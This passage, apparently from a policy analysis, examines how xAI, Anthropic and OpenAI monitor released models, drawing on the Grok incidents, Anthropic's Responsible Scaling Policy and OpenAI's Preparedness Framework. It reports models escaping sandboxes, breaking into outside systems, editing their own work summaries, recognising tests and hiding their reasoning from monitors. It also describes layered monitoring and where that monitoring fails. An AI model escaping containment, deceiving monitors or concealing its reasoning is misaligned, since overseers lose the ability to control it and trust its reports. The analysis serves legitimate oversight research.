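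A weekly probe set would probably have missed it as well, since a test run once a week has about a one in ten chance of falling within a given sixteen-hour period. Hourly tests could have caught the change overnight, but only if they went through @grok itself and included hostile threads. xAI said its other services were unaffected, so the same questions sent to the model elsewhere would have shown nothing wrong. The company already had suitable material, since it tested the @grok prompt before releases against the range of personas on X. After the incident, it also simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies.

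A simpler safeguard against this particular fault would be software that compares the full instructions reaching the model with the approved version and raises an alarm when they differ. It would have caught the old lines at once, without anyone grading replies. It would not have flagged the change over the 4 July weekend, because xAI made that change deliberately.

Another problem emerged within days. When asked what it "thought" about a subject, the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering, and xAI changed the system prompt again, as The Decoder reported in *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Developers building a probe set around hate speech would have had no reason to test for this behaviour.

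### The image case and the regulators

Pressure on xAI grew much stronger after an image-editing feature launched on X in late December 2025. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking the chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs. X restricted the feature on 8 January. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 involving children, according to Mediafax's *Scandal internațional în jurul AI-lui lui Elon Musk* (2026).

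This was a new feature with weak safeguards rather than a drift in existing behaviour. A small set of test requests to undress pictures of invented adults would have exposed the weakness on the first day, and probably before the launch. Running the same tests on images of children would be a crime in many countries, so a developer would have to infer the risk to children from the adult results.

Repeated tests would have been useful after the restrictions too. The company told Canadian officials that it had cut the number of sexualised images by about 50%, but without testing a fixed set of requests, nobody could tell whether Grok was refusing more often or fewer people were asking. Outsiders did the checking instead, including WIRED, which in June 2026 found dozens of sexualised images and videos made without the subjects' consent on Grok's public pages, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues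 Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Regulators mostly turned to laws on online platforms, privacy and consumer protection. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, which places extra duties on the largest platforms. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is also asking whether X sent it a special risk report before deploying the functions, as the DSA requires when a new function has a critical impact on a platform's risks.

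X had also published three annual risk reports under the DSA, none of which mentioned Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The DSA's duties are broader than anything in xAI's draft framework, but they still let the company decide what to assess, and a yearly report could easily miss a failure that lasts sixteen hours.

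The DSA case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 on other grounds: deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricted access to data. By early December 2026 it had fined only one other company under the DSA, the retailer Temu, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*.

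Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its own investigation in January under the Online Safety Act. On 14 October it announced that it had gathered extensive evidence and would decide whether X had complied. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X did not, it will issue a provisional view, and X can reply before a final decision. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that the company has meanwhile stopped UK users of the separate Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content.

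Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said in June that he was not satisfied the problem had been fixed, and the case could go to court. In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it misled consumers about the safety of its AI products. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also describes a lawsuit by three teenage victims in Tennessee. According to *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk's promises* (Digital Trends, 2026), X maintains that it has zero tolerance for such material, including when AI generates it.

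Around the end of August 2026, the Commission added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the list of services large enough for extra duties under the same European law, as Law360 reported in *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The risks in the X case include serious harm to mental well-being, so the Commission could plausibly take up another update like the one in April 2025, though nobody has tested this yet.

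### Whether frameworks should cover such behaviour

A developer could reply that these incidents are irrelevant to frontier safety frameworks, which are designed for catastrophic risks. A company that promises to halt a deployment over bioweapons can't sensibly make the same promise over flattery. If a framework covered every way a chatbot can go wrong, its strictest commitments would either apply constantly or have to be weakened. Other rules already deal with ordinary harms, as the Grok investigations show, and the companies reversed both of the 2025 changes within days.

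This is a good argument against adding sycophancy to the list of catastrophic risks. It is weaker on the harms themselves, because even rare harms can affect many people at ChatGPT's scale. If one in 100,000 of its weekly users had acted on dangerous encouragement, that would have been 5,000 people. Nobody knows the real number. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responded to a newspaper report about people whose conversations with a chatbot "sent them spiraling". These accounts make the concern credible but are little evidence of how common such cases are.

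The argument doesn't justify leaving behavioural measurement out of frameworks altogether. Frameworks rely on refusal training to keep dangerous help from users, and both incidents show that a routine change can alter which requests a model complies with. There is no evidence that either incident made a model more likely to help with weapons, and separate filters might have stopped such help anyway. OpenAI and xAI learned of their problems when people posted screenshots of absurd praise and Nazi jokes. But if an update weakened a model's refusals to give dangerous help, the developer would be unlikely to find out this way, because someone who gets useful advice on making a pathogen has every reason to keep quiet.

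So a framework can cover a narrow set of harms and still require regular tests of the behaviours its safeguards depend on, such as refusing dangerous requests. Developers could track sycophancy and hate speech under a separate policy, using the same software and mostly the same staff.

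## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: periodic risk reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every model it has released. This firmly commits Anthropic to reporting after release, because the next report is due even if it has launched nothing new. But each report gives the company's judgement of catastrophic risk as of a single date, and the policy sets no rate of bad behaviour at which Anthropic must act.

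### What the current policy requires

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, especially AI research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests its models for them.

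For each model, a Risk Report must give the results of capability and alignment tests, describe the safeguards in place, and discuss how well they work. Anthropic must also assess the remaining risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and outline its plans for "continuing to monitor and mitigate the relevant risks over time".

A few of Anthropic's promises apply between reports. When it describes a safeguard in a report, it must keep its future practices "in line with this description" or disclose noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. It also promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against weapons misuse, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and "red-teaming, bug bounties, and threat intelligence for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks".

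That last phrase is the policy's clearest promise of continual work on released models, but it covers searching for ways around the safeguards, not measuring how often Claude gives dangerous help in ordinary use.

Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

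An update that made Claude more likely to answer dangerous questions, but no more capable, would trigger neither. Suppose Anthropic released such an update the day after a report's coverage date, the last date the report covers. That report could appear 30 days later and the next one six months after that, so about seven months could pass before Anthropic had to publish anything about the change. Its staff might well notice the change much sooner, and the promise to keep the protections equally strong would still apply, but the policy doesn't say how often anyone must check.

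The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide on "any downstream deployment or development plans", so they could act on a bad measurement if they had one. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the Trust need to approve a report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

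Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were any good.

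### From repeated tests to regular reports

Earlier versions of the policy tied new tests to signs that a model might have become more capable. The 2023 version required Anthropic to repeat its comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

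In October 2024 Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made after a model's main training. It said the three-month limit had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. It also acknowledged having missed that limit once, by three days.

The old policy did not amount to continuous behavioural measurement either, because a model whose refusals weakened while its abilities stayed the same wouldn't have triggered the effective-compute rule. It did, however, require Anthropic to repeat tests. Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report to include test results for every model it covers, but sets no limit on how old those results can be.

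When Anthropic extended the limit, it also described the monitoring it planned under ASL-3. Vetted partners and the general public would get different levels of access. Classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time, and slower ones would review the answers afterwards. In that later review, a lightweight model would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. If someone found a new jailbreak, staff would patch it and retrain the classifiers. Where an immediate patch wasn't possible, they could change the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules.

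Anthropic called these plans non-binding, and they mostly concern screening users rather than measuring the model.

The old policy was much firmer about when to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before Version 3.0, described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the associated commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version also turned some planned protections into recommendations for the whole industry, but lowered no existing protection.

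Anthropic replaced the old commitments with two new kinds of document, the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and promises to grade its own progress openly.

Anthropic must still delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its most advanced one, or if it has strong evidence that all such competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. An April 2026 revision made explicit that the company may also pause in other circumstances.

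### Why Anthropic changed it, and the objections

Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't keep the overall risk low by itself. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also found that fixed lists of required controls for future models were too rigid.

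The tests had also become harder to interpret, which made it harder to keep a promise to stop at a set threshold. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rules. But he argues that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that abandoning them makes future trust harder among developers and between developers and governments. In a second article, he expects the new policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but sees flexibility as its fundamental design principle.

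The criticism seems fair when it comes to the pause. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause before competition had forced it to choose. A unilateral pause could hand the lead to a less careful company, but Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's reasoning also applies only to measures that slow a company down. A weekly test of how often Claude refuses dangerous requests would cost little and wouldn't slow Anthropic down, so it could promise one whatever its competitors did. The rewrite makes such a promise easier to add, because Anthropic now has to report regularly on all its released models and could include the weekly figures.

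### The evidence behind recent assessments

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's models as of 15 July. In the section on sabotage, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. The evidence includes alignment tests, experience with earlier Claude models, and experience with deliberately adversarial training processes. Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

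A detailed appendix on monitoring internal use describes automated reviews of activity after the fact, tests of how well those reviews work, human or automated checks on code changes, and classifiers that block some actions. In the terms used earlier, this is mainly a review of what agents do. Anthropic concentrates on internal use because it considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely to come from outside use. That focus makes sense for sabotage, since a model working inside Anthropic might be able to tamper with its successor's training, but it is less relevant to a customer who wants to know whether Claude's behavior has changed since last month.

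System cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, depend even more on tests before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes its contents as pre-deployment evaluations. But in the card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents that the evaluations had not predicted. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and the company disclosed the break-ins in July.

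So unexpected behaviour can change Anthropic's assessment. But a move from "very low" to "low" has no consequence under the policy, and the company released the new model.

The next model, released in November, came with something closer to a measured propensity. Anthropic placed it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

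| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If each model went through every scenario once, the gap between 3.3% and 3.1% could easily be chance, but the fall from 39% is far too large for that. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Some of the improvement could therefore come from recognising the test, and Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic also looks at monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside tests, and research into the model's inner workings.

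Anthropic could run the same scenarios on the released model every week and publish the results, to show whether later changes to the system have made escapes more common.

In early testing across Anthropic's chatbot, coding tool and Cowork product, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. The drop alone doesn't show this, because a classifier blocks fewer requests both when it makes fewer false alarms and when it misses more dangerous requests. To check, someone would have to grade a sample of the requests that got through.

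### The one threshold with a number

A number makes the threshold for automated AI research more specific. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in a single year, plausibly because of automation.

Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its August Risk Report, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR then reviewed that part of the report, with access to a private version, and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the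 researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking they had not.

This kind of disagreement is useful. The policy contained a number, so METR could compare its own estimate with it and explain publicly how close the case was. The policy contained no equivalent number that an outside reviewer could use to challenge Anthropic's account of Claude's refusals.

The review also came late. METR published it on 5 November, 113 days after the date the Risk Report described. METR had also reviewed the same part of the February report. It published the original and updated versions of that review together on 8 May, when it still expected Anthropic to revise the public text (METR, 2026).

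On 10 November Anthropic disclosed, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to the system card's conclusion because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three.

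Some of the policy's most ambitious plans apply once the threshold is met. Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and for worrying conduct by staff or AI systems. It also plans to systematically assess Claude's "behavioral patterns and propensities". The logging would be a fairly strong form of continuous monitoring, but only of work inside the company. The assessments could cover released models, though Anthropic hasn't said how often it would do them.

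Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. If progress is fast enough, a report every six months may describe a situation that has already changed.

### What Anthropic does outside the policy

Where legal duties go beyond the Responsible Scaling Policy or differ from it, Anthropic covers them in separate documents. For California, this is the Frontier Compliance Framework. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic names both the framework and the policy as a basis for its risk tests. The main difference is that Anthropic must follow the framework by law, while the policy is voluntary and the board can change it after consulting the Trust, as it did four times between April and July 2026. A legal duty to follow a framework makes its promises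 more reliable, but doesn't by itself oblige the company to measure anything the framework leaves out.

Some of Anthropic's most relevant work is voluntary. The company publishes threat-intelligence reports about misuse it has discovered, and it built Clio for studying conversations and Petri for auditing models, both described earlier. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to use either tool on its released models at regular intervals.

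Under its roadmap, Anthropic has built another tool that could serve this purpose, an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Its goal was to find them at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined, and it met that goal in October 2026, about three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company compared the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal required only a report on that comparison, but such a system could test the live safeguards every night and record how often it succeeded.

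In late November Anthropic went well beyond what the policy requires. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay wasn't a response to an incident. Anthropic must also now wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that it checks how significant new training methods would affect monitorability before adopting them.

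Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a less reliable source, releases will resume once Anthropic is better at flagging misuse.

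These steps are evidence that Anthropic will do some costly things without a rule forcing it to. But it could reverse most of them at any time without breaking a promise in the policy. Amodei (2026) describes them as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and says he hopes to formalise them over time. If better detection of misuse really is the condition for new releases, Anthropic could start by publishing how much misuse its monitors catch now and how much they would have to catch before the pause ends.

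## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: monitoring expanded faster than the written commitments

In 2026 OpenAI greatly expanded monitoring of its most capable models after some of them broke into another company's systems in July. But it has described the new system only in blog posts, and the framework in force, which dates from April 2025, commits the company to little once a model is in use. OpenAI also designed most of the new monitoring to catch single dangerous events rather than to measure how often a released model misbehaves.

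### What the framework promises after release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "Tracked Categories" of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and one that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

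Before deploying a model covered by the framework, OpenAI runs automated capability tests and summarises them in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches the High level, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI promises to identify how it will measure each safeguard's efficacy and what level the safeguard must reach. With both defined, OpenAI could easily repeat the test every week, but it doesn't promise to.

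OpenAI has to reassess if a new or updated deployment has a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the associated risks. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release, a small update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and a major new feature to which the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

The most relevant promise for a model already in use is one sentence long. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't commit to looking for such evidence at any set interval or to finishing the review by any deadline.

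Suppose a routine update makes a model answer 1% of dangerous biology questions instead of 0.1%. The model is no more capable, so the update wouldn't call for a new Capabilities Report. Someone would have to notice the change before anyone could argue that the old Safeguards Report no longer applies. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, would then have to decide whether it still applies.

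OpenAI covers monitoring in more detail in an appendix. It lists possible safeguards, including AI models that watch for harmful requests, other AI models that supervise agents, and target response times for human monitoring teams. One item is fairly close to a behavioural measure: experience with earlier deployments should show "no significant evidence of unexpected value alignment failures". This test is easy to pass if nobody has checked for such failures. OpenAI also says the whole appendix is illustrative and not a definitive list.

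The framework sets a high bar for severe harm, so it doesn't cover a good deal of behaviour, including the kind of sycophancy GPT-4o showed in 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in the 2025 version and now addresses it through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The framework lists two propensities as "Research Categories", sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and undermining safeguards. OpenAI mainly promises to study these and to publish summaries where feasible. The one firmer requirement is that if a model at the High level shows a tendency to undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold up despite it. But OpenAI sets no schedule for checking whether a released model has developed this tendency.

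Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, go further and argue that the text guarantees no mitigation practices at all. They are right in the sense that OpenAI has committed to a procedure that doesn't guarantee any particular safeguard. OpenAI does require sufficient safeguards before it deploys models at the High level, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides what is sufficient and can accept whatever risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the leadership appoints its members and can act without it, though the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it acknowledges the adjustment publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

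### The missing rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI had found that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

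OpenAI does not seem to have published a rewritten version of the framework by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, linked to the announcement of the 2025 framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to a statement about its training methods quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

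That leaves only the two older versions to compare. In the first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to keep improving "suites of evaluations and other monitoring solutions" and to indicate its current level of risk with and without safeguards. In the 2025 version, it replaced rerunning capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a practice it now calls flawed, with an assessment of each safeguard. It also gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of "continuously red-teaming and assessing the effectiveness of our safeguards". This phrase is the closest OpenAI comes to promising regular testing after release, but it appears in the change log, and OpenAI did not make it a commitment in the main text.

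The delay matters most for Astra. In April 2025, OpenAI hadn't worked out its safeguards for the Critical level. It promised to halt further development of any model at that level until it had, and said it expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused its internal work on Astra on 7 August, and the September announcement has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. OpenAI may well have kept its promise. But it didn't update the framework as expected, so the conditions for the most dangerous model it has designated are in a blog post rather than in the framework. OpenAI can replace a blog post without the Safety Advisory Group review that a change to the framework requires. The conditions may also fall outside California's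 rule that developers must follow the frameworks they publish.

### How the monitoring works

By March 2026, OpenAI had a monitor for its internal coding agents. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the agents' actions and reasoning after each session, and passed suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). But OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

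The August expansion added classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). Constantin estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed, so a training run with $10 million of computing would cost about $12 million. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also applied it to every use of Astra with tools.

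The aim was an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin counts the 30 minutes from the concerning activity itself, while Infosecurity Magazine counts them from its detection. Under the second reading, the target would be much weaker, because it sets no limit on how long detection takes.

On 29 October OpenAI described a system with four layers, which Diario TI's *OpenAI* sets out in detail. Cheap checks come first and expensive ones later:

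- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns inside the model. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible, so they raise many false alarms. It isn't yet sure that they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also forwards a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.
- In Layer 1, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works) and its use of tools.
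- In Layer 2, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to test what happened. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another for behaviour that alignment researchers should study.
- Layer 3 applies to sensitive work. It compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the AI reviewer, so the most important work skips the first layer. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. Because the August system relied on classifiers reading every token, the 20% figure may no longer be accurate for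 these runs.

The table below summarises coverage and urgent alerts as Diario TI describes them.

| Work | What OpenAI monitors | What happens with urgent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Training of frontier models | Every reinforcement learning run | They can wake someone at any hour |
| Evaluations and internal use with tools | Everything for models at Astra's level or above, and most work with others above GPT-5.5 Thinking | Staff receive them in working hours |
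| Internal use of Codex | All traffic | OpenAI has switched off paging |
| Customers' use with tools | Models past the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, on some interfaces | OpenAI's staff don't routinely review them, but business customers can receive alerts |

Paging is limited because of false alarms. As the earlier arithmetic shows, when a behaviour is rare, most alarms will be false even if the monitor is very accurate. But an alert that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday could wait 63 hours, until someone starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause the flagged activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

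OpenAI's monitoring is weakest when customers use the model. The system can pause a conversation, but it has less information to work with when a customer's contract forbids OpenAI to retain data. OpenAI has some reason to accept this limit, since a business may not want OpenAI's staff reading its agents' work. But as a result, OpenAI's staff are least likely to see an alert when the model is working outside the company.

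In November, OpenAI gave a broader account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trusts the model's alignment least and relies on isolation and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models train without internet access, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. Staff can also use a "Control Room" to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

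Once employees use a model for practical work, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack and internal code. OpenAI then depends more on system-level protections, real-time monitoring and the model's alignment.

OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings", and wherever its staff use them with tools. This is a large advance since March. But OpenAI gives no figure, so "most" could mean 51% of settings or 99%, and the unmonitored settings could be the busiest ones. The company also says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording is looser than the framework's procedure.

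### Alerts on single events and measured rates

OpenAI's new system mostly flags single sessions rather than measuring how often a behaviour occurs, and most of what the company publishes about its models' behaviour in use describes individual cases.

In September, OpenAI set up a scheme for disclosing misalignment more quickly and published six incidents. In one, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 instances of this but didn't publish how many summaries it had checked, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that such reports shouldn't be considered "reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models".

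OpenAI does publish test results for its newer models. *How we measure alignment* describes the tests behind the GPT-6.2 system cards. These tests check whether agents bypass restrictions, mislead users, take destructive actions, carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, or break the Model Spec. OpenAI repeats these fixed tests across model generations and deployments to find known problems that have come back. The tests are a probe set in the sense used earlier. To use them for monitoring after release, OpenAI would only need to run them on the released system at fixed intervals and publish the results each time.

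The results would still need checking against real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about a test's purpose respect warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The tests may therefore make those models look worse than they are, which is the opposite of the usual worry. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in production, so the tests are useful for comparing two models, but not for estimating how often either misbehaves in use.

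OpenAI also studies real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described earlier, gives true rates for GPT-5.4 over a single two-week period after its release. Head Topics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* indicates that OpenAI now compares models on anonymised real conversations as part of measuring alignment.

In another study, OpenAI used AI judges to find points in past conversations where the user's mood worsened and to assess whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec. This helps researchers decide where to look, but it doesn't show how common breaches are. The rates could be 20% and 10%, or 0.02% and 0.01%.

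For released models, OpenAI publishes incident reports, test results and an occasional research paper with measured rates. It doesn't appear to publish any rate regularly, and the framework doesn't require it to.

OpenAI's monitoring system already has most of what it would need to estimate the total number of unauthorised actions. Because Layer 0 forwards a random 5% of unflagged traffic, each case found in that sample represents about twenty. Suppose that in one week the later layers confirm 300 cases of unauthorised action in flagged sessions and 4 in the random sample. The estimated total is 300 + 4 × 20 = 380. With only 4 cases in the sample, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 320 to 505, but the estimate is precise enough to notice if the number doubles. It would miss anything the later layers failed to recognise, and OpenAI would have to use the same random sampling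 on its customers' traffic.

Cost is a poor reason not to do this. The 20% overhead is for monitoring whole training runs, where missing a single escape could be serious. Measuring a rate takes only a sample, which is cheap by the estimates given earlier.

### Astra and the limits of reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

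By this definition, Astra is probably harder to monitor than its predecessors. Diario TI reports that OpenAI found advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. A chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was with earlier models, though the finding doesn't show that Astra regularly hides anything.

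Penalising misconduct that shows up in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide it, as OpenAI has observed in earlier research. When a training sample sets off the monitors, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data. Some bad behaviour may keep earning rewards as a result, but OpenAI seems to think this is better than teaching the model to hide it. That is reasonable as long as staff correct the behaviour in some other way. In guidelines published in September, OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks that reward cheating and the graders that score the results, while keeping the chain of thought hidden from those graders.

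A decline in monitorability can also make a problem look smaller. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of an older model's bad sessions and confirms 90 per million, so the true number is 100 per million. With a newer model, it catches only 40% and confirms 60, so the true number is 150. The confirmed count has fallen by a third even though bad sessions have become more common. Outsiders can't correct for this, because OpenAI didn't publish its monitors' detection rates when it described the system in October. It reported only that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two sister models, and conceded that part of the advantage came from instructions it had tuned for Sol.

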